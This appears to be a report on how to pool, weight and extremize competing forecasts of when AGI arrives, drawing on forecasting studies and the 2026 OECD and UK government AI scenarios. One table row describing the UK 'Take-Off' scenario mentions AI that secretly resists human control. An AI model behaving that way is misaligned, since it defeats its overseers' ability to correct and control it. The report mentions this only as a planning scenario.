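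One general argument for the linear pool is that, whatever happens, its Brier score is better (lower) than the forecasters' average score. The gap equals the average squared distance between their forecasts and the pool, which is 0.13 here. If AGI is on sale by the deadline, the three sources' scores average 0.443 and the pool scores 0.314. If it isn't, they average 0.323 and the pool scores 0.194. The more the sources disagree, the more an analyst gains by averaging them instead of picking one at random, although the best source may still beat the average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends this result to a large family of scoring rules. The family does not include the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic pool is the natural counterpart for that score.

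The logarithmic pool also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose a report triples the odds for all three sources. The logarithmic pool gives 60% whether we update each source before pooling or update the pooled probability afterwards. The linear pool gives 56% if we update first and 70% if we pool first.

### Pooling forecasts of a date

Suppose the three sources give normal distributions for the date of AGI, centred on 2028, 2035 and 2050, with standard deviations of 2, 5 and 10 years. On a graph of cumulative probability against time, an analyst can average the three curves vertically or horizontally. Vertical averaging takes the mean of the three probabilities for each year, which is the linear pool. Horizontal averaging takes the mean of the three dates at which the curves reach 10%, then 20%, and so on, which is quantile averaging. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability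 Distributions* (2023) describes both methods this way and proposes averaging at an angle in between.

| Rule | Median date | Standard deviation | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities (linear pool) | 2034 | 11.3 years | 34% |
| Average the quantiles | 2038 | 5.7 years | 9% |
| Take the median probability for each year | 2035 | About 5 years | 16% |
| Logarithmic pool of the distributions | 2030 | 3.2 years | 54% |

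The same three forecasts give anything from a 9% to a 54% chance of AGI by 2030, depending on the rule.

*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that averaging the quantiles of bell curves averages their centres and widths. For sources with standard deviations of 2, 5 and 10 years, the result is another bell curve with a standard deviation of (2 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5.7 years. The distance between the centres does not affect this width, so the combined forecast would be just as narrow if the last source's curve were centred on 2090. The linear pool keeps a share of each source's distribution in its original place, so it is wide when the sources are far apart.

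The logarithmic pool multiplies the distributions together, so a year gets a substantial probability only if no source gives it a very low one. The 2028 source gives almost no probability to the 2040s, so the pool does too. The most confident source therefore has the most influence on the result, even if its confidence is unjustified. The result also depends on the order of the steps. Pooling the full distributions first gives a 54% chance of AGI by 2030, but taking each source's chance of AGI by 2030 (84%, 16% and 2%) and pooling those gives 22%. The linear pool gives 34% either way.

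Averaging dates is harder with real AGI forecasts, because many people put some probability on "never" or "not this century". A panellist who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 may have no date by which she is 90% sure it will have arrived. She then has no 90% date to average with the other sources' dates, but averaging the probabilities for each year still works.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

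A linear pool can be wide because each source's distribution is wide or because the distributions are centered on different values. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is exactly the sum of the parts due to these two causes.

Let source $i$ have mean date $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $m$ be the mean of the pool. To draw a date $X$ from the pool, pick a source at random according to the weights, then draw a date from its distribution. The distance from $m$ is $(X - \mu_i) + (\mu_i - m)$. When we square this and average over the source's dates, the cross term vanishes, because $X - \mu_i$ averages to zero. That leaves $\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - m)^2$, and averaging over the sources gives

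$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{average individual uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (\mu_i - m)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

In the example, the average of the three variances is (4 + 25 + 100)/3 = 43. The pool's mean is 2037.7, and the variance of the three means around it is 84.2. The total variance is therefore 127.2, which gives a standard deviation of 11.3 years. Disagreement between the forecasts accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

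The split affects what an analyst should do next. If everyone on a panel forecasts 2040 with a standard deviation of 15 years, they have little to gain from discussing their forecasts. If half are certain of 2025 and half are certain of 2055, the pooled forecast has the same mean and standard deviation, but at least half the panel is badly wrong, and the analyst should find out why.

LEAP fitted a curve to each person's answers to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between people. Across all questions, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the variance in experts' forecasts but only 37% in the public's, so members of the public disagreed more, relative to the doubt they expressed, than experts did. The balance varied by question and date. For the share of US working hours that AI assists, individual uncertainty fell from 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 to 53% in forecasts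 for 2030.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, took the split a step further. They asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what economic growth would be under each. This let them separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. For annual US growth in the five years to 2030, they found:

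| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

The economists' disagreement was therefore almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the outcome at a given pace of AI progress rose to 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about the pace still accounted for only 0.2%. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree mainly about AI rather than economics.

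The 0.3% is probably too low. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two will happen as disagreement about growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have pictured different AI systems under the same label. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% even with rapid progress, compared with 2.5% overall, so disagreement about the chance of rapid progress could hardly change these forecasts. The result is good evidence of why economists disagree about growth, but it doesn't explain disagreement about the date of AGI.

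The same study shows how much the choice of formula matters with real answers. For growth to 2030 under rapid progress, the medians of the economists' 10% and 90% points were 1.2% and 5.5%, while the linear pool's points were 1.2% and 6.4%. These two ranges are much closer to each other than those in the invented example because the economists disagreed less. Karger and colleagues use the medians for their main results because they expect them to be more accurate, and they use the pool to show disagreement.

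### When to push a forecast towards 0 or 1

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a similar proof by Hora for distributions, such as forecasts of a date. The average is underconfident, so events with a high averaged probability happen more often than that probability implies. Krüger shows that the size of the error depends on how much the forecasters disagree.

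*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* illustrates the reason with two doctors. One looks only at a patient's MRI scan and the other only at a blood test, and both results are reassuring. The first doctor gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Suppose the second does too, and that half of all such patients are healthy. Each test then multiplies the odds of good health by 9, so together they give odds of 81 to 1, or 99%. Averaging the two forecasts still gives 90%, which reflects the evidence from only one test.

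Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. A common method multiplies the logarithm of the logarithmic pool's odds by a factor $d$ greater than 1, which is the same as raising those odds to the power $d$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ext}}}{1-p_{\text{ext}}} = \left(\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}}\right)^{d}.$$

For the two doctors, a factor of $d = 2$ gives the right answer. If both had looked at the same scan, the second opinion would add nothing and the right factor would be 1. For $n$ calibrated sources that start from even odds, the right factor is about $n$ if they share no evidence and 1 if they share all of it. For the three sources that give 90%, 40% and 2%, the logarithmic pool gives 33% with a factor of 1 and 11% with a factor of 3. AGI forecasters who all follow METR's measurements and the same company announcements share much of their evidence, so the right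 factor for them is much closer to 1 than to $n$.

Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. The formula moves every probability below 50% towards zero, which assumes that 50% was the starting point. Suppose the sensible estimate before seeing any evidence is 5%, and two sources with separate evidence both give 20%. Each source's evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75. Together they justify a probability of 54%, but the formula with $d = 2$ gives 6%. For AGI by 2030, there is no agreed starting estimate, so it isn't clear which way to push.

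Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool by passing it through an adjustable curve fitted to past outcomes. This avoids guessing how much evidence the sources share, but it requires many settled questions of the same kind.

The proofs of underconfidence also assume that the sources are calibrated. Nicholas Carlini's readers gave ranges for AI progress that were far too narrow. If AGI forecasters make the same mistake, the extra width of a linear pool helps offset it. Averaging quantiles gives a smaller variance than a linear pool, as Cooke (2022) discusses in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* notes that the result can be too narrow when the individual forecasts are too narrow. For AGI dates, a plain linear pool without extremizing seems the safest default. The analyst should publish the separate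 forecasts with it, so that readers can see how much of the width comes from disagreement.

### Judges, human and artificial

These formulas use only the sources' numbers, which may not be enough. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that can be put in medical terms. Three equally common types of patient have a 10%, 50% and 70% chance of a disease. One doctor can't tell the first two types apart, so she gives both 30% and the third 70%. Her colleague can't tell the last two apart, so he gives both 60% and the first 10%.

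Someone who knows what each doctor can see can combine their forecasts perfectly. If the first doctor says 30% and the second says 60%, the patient must be the middle type and the answer is 50%. If the first says 70% and the second says 60%, the answer is 70%, with all the weight on the first doctor. If the first says 30% and the second says 10%, the answer is 10%, with all the weight on the second. No fixed weights give all three answers, so combining the forecasts correctly requires knowing what each doctor can see.

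A judge who reads the sources' reasoning can try to find out why their forecasts differ. She might learn that the source giving 2% had assumed a strict cap on running costs, or that the source giving 90% had relied on an announcement the company later withdrew. The Delphi method lets a group do something similar. Experts forecast anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, and revise their forecasts over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI's future from 2014 to 2024, and describe a newer version that uses generative AI to shorten the process. But people who have read one another's arguments no longer make independent errors, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

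AI systems can act as judges too. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested several ways of combining ten AI forecasts of the same event. Each of ten agents searched the news independently and gave a probability. A supervisor agent then read their reasoning, identified where they disagreed and ran new searches to settle those points, for example by looking up how often similar events had happened. Its answer replaced the plain mean only when it had high confidence in the change. Finally, the system extremized the result with a factor of √3. The Brier scores below are for 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasting, and lower is better:

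| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One AI forecast, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| AI judge that reads all ten forecasts but does no research | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that does further research | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with extremizing | 0.1076 |
| Median of human superforecasters | 0.1110 |

The judge that did no research was worse than a simple average, because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. Further research made the supervisor slightly better than the average. The full system improved on the average by 0.0064, with about a quarter of the gain coming from the supervisor and the rest from extremizing. The full system's lead over the superforecasters was too small to be statistically significant.

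Extremizing worked here even though the ten agents ran on similar models and had access to much the same news. Alur and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to hedge towards 50%, so that a model may answer 60% when 85% would be right. The correction therefore mainly offset underconfidence, and the same factor might make forecasts worse when the sources are already overconfident.

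On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two scored 0.106. A less accurate source can therefore improve a combined forecast if it makes different mistakes.

AI forecasters often make the same mistakes as each other. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared human forecasters of growth, inflation and unemployment with a language model playing many personas. The personas were about as accurate as the people, but the spread of their forecasts was roughly a hundred times smaller. An analyst who pooled the personas' forecasts would find almost no disagreement, but she would in effect be consulting the same forecaster many times.

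AI forecasters have improved since these studies, as the Metaculus Cup win in September 2026 showed. By late 2026, an AI that does its own research is a strong choice for combining forecasts of events a few months away. Its value for AGI dates is less certain. The supervisor in the 2025 system improved on the average by looking up facts that some agents had missed or got wrong. An AI could do the same for AGI forecasts by catching mismatched definitions and outdated figures. But much of the disagreement is about what benchmark results imply for real work, and looking up facts won't settle that.

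## How much weight each source should get

The pools in the previous examples gave every source equal weight. Equal weighting is itself a judgement, because it assumes that one company's forecast is as informative as a survey of thousands of researchers. An analyst who wants better weights can test the sources on questions with known answers, or grade them by how they arrived at their forecasts.

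### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The best-known method of testing experts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it on volcanoes, food poisoning, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets. Each expert answers the questions the analyst cares about, plus about ten or more "seed" questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

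For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are right, the bins should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, compares these ideal shares $p_k$ with the shares $s_k$ that the bins caught over $N$ questions:

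$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

$T$ is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large.

A second score, for informativeness, is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. It measures how concentrated her forecasts are compared with an even spread over the range of everyone's answers, and halving the width of her 90% range roughly doubles it. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, then uses the weights in a linear pool.

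Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 questions:

| Expert | Answers in each bin (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 86% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 14% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 | About 0 |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but half the answers fall outside them. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while informativeness scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so calibration mostly determines the weights. Informativeness matters mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

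### How the classical model has done

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that an ordinary statistical test would reject their probabilities. The researchers set performance weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions, compared them with equal weights on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights outscored equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their score was typically 1.63 times as high. They did better because their forecasts were narrower, although equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43.

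Cooke and colleagues also checked whether some experts had just been lucky, by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The differences between experts seem to be real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might be enough to explain about a fifth of them.

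*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison judged Cooke's performance weights by Cooke's own scoring formula, and on the same questions used to set them. Using separate questions to set and test the weights fixes the second problem but not the first. Measured simply by distance from the truth, the average of the experts' best guesses had 1.46 times the error of the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times the error of the median of a performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them. The weights cut the remaining error by about 12%, but this comparison also tested them on the questions used to set them.

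The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. The researchers calculated the weights using different sets of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

### What test questions about AI would need

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when the questions share a cause, an expert who is surprised only once, by that cause, may be marked down on every question. In simulations with dependent questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

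Correlation between questions is a serious problem for AI, where many benchmark scores rise together. Calleo finds that if the underlying correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. Splitting the questions at random doesn't help, because the same surprise affects both halves.

A good set of test questions would cover quantities that speed up or slow down for different reasons, such as benchmark scores, chip deliveries, company revenue, the use of AI in hospitals and the time it takes to connect a data centre to the grid. It should include some that moved more slowly than people expected, to expose forecasters who always answer "sooner". The analyst should also record what each question depends on, so that someone can later estimate the correlations between questions.

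The experts must not know the answers, which is hard to ensure in a field where researchers publish results within days. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for measurements that someone has made but not yet published. For example, METR could ask forecasters to guess the time horizon of a model it has tested but not yet reported on.

Even a good test would suit survey respondents and superforecasters better than other sources. A trend model can be given only data from before some past date and tested on what followed, but its builders chose its design knowing what happened next. Company leaders are unlikely to answer 20 questions with ranges. So Cooke's method looks most useful for weighting people within a panel, and much less useful for weighting a company, a model and a survey against each other. Like other short-range records, it is also little help with dates around 2050.

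### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have been combining forecasts for over fifty years and keep finding that a plain average does at least as well as cleverly chosen weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the name of this puzzle to a 2004 paper by James Stock and Mark Watson. The most popular explanation is that analysts have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and their estimates are bad when they have little data.

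Suppose two forecasters make unbiased, independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, so an analyst who somehow knew the best weights would gain only 4%. If she gives the first forecaster some other weight $w$, the variance is

$$0.60 + 2.5\,(w - 0.6)^2.$$

If she estimates $w$ from $N$ past questions, her estimate will typically be off by about $0.48/\sqrt{N}$ (assuming normally distributed errors), which makes the expected variance about $0.60 + 0.58/N$. With 10 past questions, the expected variance is 0.66, which is worse than with equal weights. She needs about 23 questions to match equal weights, and 100 questions would only lower the variance to 0.606. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a similar result by Graham Elliott, that the possible gains from the best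 weights are often too small to make up for the error in estimating them.

Unequal weights help more when one forecaster is much worse than the other. With variances of 1 and 4, the combined forecast has a variance of 0.80 under the best weights and 1.25 under equal weights, so even a rough estimate of each forecaster's accuracy from ten questions is useful. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the puzzle and Cooke's results. Professional economic forecasts tend to be of similar quality, whereas Cooke's panels mix a few well-calibrated experts with many who are badly overconfident.

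Past errors are also a poor guide when the world changes. Such structural breaks are another common explanation of the puzzle, and AI forecasting may have had one around 2024, when time horizons started growing faster. Weights based on errors from before then would favour people who had extrapolated the slower trend.

Equal weights do not correct a bias that every source shares, and they make the average depend on how the analyst counts sources. The three forecasts in the previous section gave AGI a 90%, 40% and 2% chance of being on sale by the end of 2030. If they came from a company, a trend model and a survey respectively, and the company had repeated its forecast in three documents, entering all three documents would raise the plain average from 44% to 62%. The analyst should first combine sources that share their evidence, then give each group equal weight.

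The quality of an average also depends on the quality of its sources. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested several ways of combining language models' answers and found equal weights competitive when all the models were strong, but fragile when unreliable ones were added. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that people's best guesses include so many enormous errors that their average may never stabilize, however many people the analyst asks. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because no probability can exceed 100%.

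There is little reason to give experts more weight for agreeing with their colleagues. Cooke (2025) reports in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts doesn't predict how well a panel performs. Adding more people of the same kind also helps little beyond a small group. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) finds that five to ten forecasters provide nearly all the benefit of averaging economists' forecasts.

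### Grading evidence as medicine does

Medicine has a well-developed system for judging evidence without test questions. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates how certain researchers can be about a treatment's effect on a particular outcome, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, and have to say why. The five kinds of problem all have counterparts in AI forecasting:

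| Reason to lower certainty | Example in medicine | Example in AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors knew which patients had received the drug | A company defines, measures and announces its own success |
| Inconsistency | Trials find clearly different effects | Informed forecasters give dates of 2027 and 2050 |
| Indirectness | The trial patients were younger than those who need treatment | Self-contained benchmark tasks stand in for real jobs |
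| Imprecision | Too few patients took part | Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was somewhere between 5.3 and 60.6 hours |
| Selective publication | Drug companies shelve disappointing trials | AI companies announce their best results and redact much of the rest |

Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance when the likely biases would have worked against the result. This also works well for statements that go against the source's own interest, such as a safety group moving its predicted AGI dates later.

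The starting levels don't carry over to AGI forecasting. The field has nothing like a randomised trial, so every source would start at "low", and most would drop at least one level for indirectness alone. Rating nearly every source "very low" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help an analyst choose between them.

GRADE also doesn't produce weights. Reviewers who combine medical trials usually set weights statistically, giving more to trials with narrower margins of error. A trial's margin is normally narrow because it enrolled more patients, but a forecaster's can be narrow just because she is sure of herself. If three forecasters give AGI dates with standard deviations of 2, 5 and 10 years, the medical formula (one over the variance) gives the most confident one 83% of the weight.

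The practice of giving a separate reason for each downgrade does transfer. If an analyst writes "low, because the company chose the definition," others can check that reason and dispute it.

### Two attempts in AI forecasting

In a review whose inputs date from around 2022, Epoch AI tried to quantify how much to trust five models and five judgement-based forecasts of transformative or general AI. Eight staff members estimated how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. Among the models, Ajeya Cotra's, which is based on biological comparisons, got half of the average weight. Tom Davidson's got the next largest share, 0.28. His model treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

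People disagreed widely about the weights behind these averages. One person gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Applying each person's weights to the models' published probabilities for 2050 gives results from 16% to 41%. Doing the same for the judgement-based forecasts gives 54% to 59%, because those forecasts were much closer together. Weights matter most when sources disagree, and people also find it hardest to agree on the weights in those cases.

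Epoch AI had sound reasons for using a linear pool for the models and a logarithmic pool for the judgements. If exactly one of several models is right, and each model's weight is its chance of being the right one, then the overall probability of AGI is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Judgements are different because each forecaster has already taken several models into account, which also means that the two lists overlap. Cotra's personal forecast appears among the judgements, and staff who trusted her model tended to trust her forecast as well.

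In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues give a "high" rating to capital investment, trends in computing power and the shift towards earlier AGI dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data) "medium". They give a "low" rating to specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic effects.

These ratings can't serve as weights, because a note to the table says they don't measure accuracy in predicting specific dates. Even perfectly consistent trends in computing power can leave open whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048. The "high" rating for capital investment is also generous. GRADE's criteria would lower the rating for bias, because companies use investment to support their own forecasts, and for indirectness, because fear of rivals also drives investment.

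Still, the table's modest claims about dates are justified. Sarma and colleagues argue that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of AI or superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. If they are right, Epoch AI's two decimal places give a false impression of precision, and an analyst who splits the weight evenly between the two groups isn't ignoring any available evidence.

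### Lower the weight, correct the bias or widen the range

A faulty source doesn't always deserve less weight. It depends on what is wrong with it.

A source should get less weight when its number has little to do with the truth. For example, if a chief executive would announce that AGI is near whether or not it is, adjusting the forecast can't make it informative.

If a source's error is predictable, it is better to correct the error than to give the source less weight. Company leaders' short-range claims, for example, usually come true late. Suppose a leader says that a new kind of agent will be ready in six months, and an outside forecaster with no inside knowledge says three years. Todd estimates that claims like the leader's take six to 18 months to come true, so the corrected forecast is about one year. Cutting the leader's weight to 20% instead gives an average of two and a half years,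 which ignores most of what the leader knows.

Widening is for sources whose forecasts are centred in about the right place but have ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a model gives AGI dates centred on 2028 with a standard deviation of two years, and its past 90% ranges have contained the answer only half the time. If its forecasts follow a bell curve, their standard deviations should have been about 2.4 times as large. Widening this one to 4.9 years lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from 84% to 66% without moving the median date.

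An analyst should correct for each fault in a source only once. If they have already moved a company's date back because the company is optimistic, they shouldn't also give the company less weight for that reason.

### Reweighting the three forecasts

Suppose an analyst gives the company a weight of 0.2, and the trend model and the survey 0.4 each. The linear pool is then

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 2\% = 35\%,$$

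down from 44% with equal weights. The logarithmic pool falls from 33% to 22%.

She could defend these weights if the company gave no reasoning, chose its own definition of AGI and was about to sell shares. But she could also defend the reverse. The company may have seen models that nobody else has, and the survey may be nearly two years old by the time it appears, as the latest AI Impacts survey was. Researchers in that survey also badly underestimated progress in mathematics. A third possibility is that the trend model runs on the company's own data, in which case the two should share the weight of a single source:

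| Company, model, survey | Main reason | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | No good basis for telling them apart | 44% | 33% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Nobody can check the company's claim | 35% | 22% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | The survey is out of date | 52% | 48% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | The model relies on the company's data | 34% | 18% |

All four sets of weights are reasonable, so an analyst who picks one after seeing the results could choose her answer. It is better to set limits on the weights in advance. If she decides that no source should get less than 0.2 or more than 0.5, the linear pool can be anywhere from 31% to 57%, and the logarithmic pool from 16% to 55%. For AGI dates, where no record is long enough to rank the sources, she could reasonably publish the equal-weight figure with the range beside it: "44%, or 31–57% under other weights we could defend". This range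 shows only how much the choice of weights matters, and is not a confidence interval, because all three sources could be wrong together.

Moving 0.1 of the weight from the survey to the company raises the linear pool by about nine percentage points. It is hard to settle whether a weight should move by 0.1, so the analyst's time is usually better spent finding out why the survey's estimate is 2%.

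## Planning when the forecast stays wide

In the last example, changing the weights within defensible limits moved the chance of AGI by 2030 from 31% to 57%. A ministry that has to set next year's budget can't wait for someone to narrow that range. Two official bodies dealt with this in 2026 by publishing scenarios, which describe several possible futures that planners can test their plans against. Like the forecasters, these bodies drew on expert opinion and measured trends, but they didn't combine the two into a single number.

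### The OECD's four scenarios

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They reviewed published research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and used standard foresight methods, such as scanning for early signs of change and mapping the forces behind a trend. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts.

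The scenarios rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, with 5 meaning roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Scores stay there if progress stalls, but if it accelerates, they reach 5 on seven of the abilities by 2030 and 4 on the two that involve robots.

To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's time horizons under a different rule for each. The starting point for software was GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with a doubling time of seven months:

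| Scenario | Rule for the time horizon | Software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
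| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

These days are 24 hours long, so 24 days is about 580 hours of work, or more than 14 working weeks. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", but changing it can move the forecast by years. They calculate that the fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if it took 3% less.

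### Five British scenarios on three trajectories

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) focuses more on what people do with AI than on its capabilities. Capability is one of the report's six "critical uncertainties". The others are who controls and can use the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. There were five uncertainties then, and giving each one two extreme outcomes produced 32 combinations. The team eliminated those that didn't hold together, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption and rewrote every scenario:

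| AI in 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, little economic gain, few job losses |
| | Open Frontier | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best; misuse is widespread |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
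| | Transformation Economy | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and profits go abroad |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Rapid growth, an arms race, and AI that secretly resists human control |

The OECD's method is better for working out what AI might be able to do, because it separates abilities that may improve at different speeds. In its "Forgetful AI" variant, for example, memory lags behind everything else. The British method is better for a department that wants to know what it will have to deal with. Two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same level of AI but opposite effects on jobs, so a labour ministry wouldn't know which to prepare for even if it had a perfect forecast of capability. The British scenarios leave out any response by the UK government because they are meant for testing possible responses.

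The two reports are not independent. Hamish Hobbs, who led the drafting of the OECD paper, is among the experts thanked in the British report for advice or review, and both reports describe the robots of their fastest scenarios in almost the same words. The OECD says its paper also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Agreement among these three official documents should therefore count for much less than three separate findings.

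### How the scenarios look in late 2026

The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, and AI has since overtaken some of the scenarios. In the scenario where progress stalls, the software horizon stops at about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly past that two months before the OECD paper came out, though within the margin of error. By April 2026, even the low end of Claude Mythos Preview's range was almost twice the four and a half hours.

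*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information's account of METR's latest update. A 40-hour week is already close to the 48 hours that the "slows" scenario gives for mid-2030. Even the fastest rule, started in October 2025, gives only about nine hours for November 2026, or 14 after allowing for METR's change of tasks in January. At the reported pace, AI would reach the 580 hours of the "continues" scenario around January 2028, two and a half years earlier than in that scenario.

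The time horizon for software measures only part of what the OECD's nine ability ratings describe, so it doesn't show that AI as a whole is ahead of the fastest scenario. METR's tests found models still weak at work that requires judgement, and Naam found much shorter horizons in real research at OpenAI and Google. The OECD's list of uncertainties has held up better than its numbers. Hobbs and colleagues expected the fastest progress on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but were unsure how far it would carry over to other work. A year later, Newsroom America reports that the training that improved coding and mathematics is still hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

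One of those uncertainties has narrowed. In 2025, the evidence on whether AI speeds up software work conflicted. One set of trials found that programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster, while another trial found that experienced developers took about 20% longer with them. METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic now points towards a real acceleration of AI research.

A planner can still use the OECD scenarios by restarting each from the AI capabilities of late 2026. Progress could stall next year, but agents would still be able to do a week's programming about half the time. The British scenarios need a similar adjustment, although they are newer and start from a 12-hour horizon. On their slow trajectory, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that take an experienced person days, but AI could already do such tasks with 50% reliability five months after the scenarios were published.

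### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

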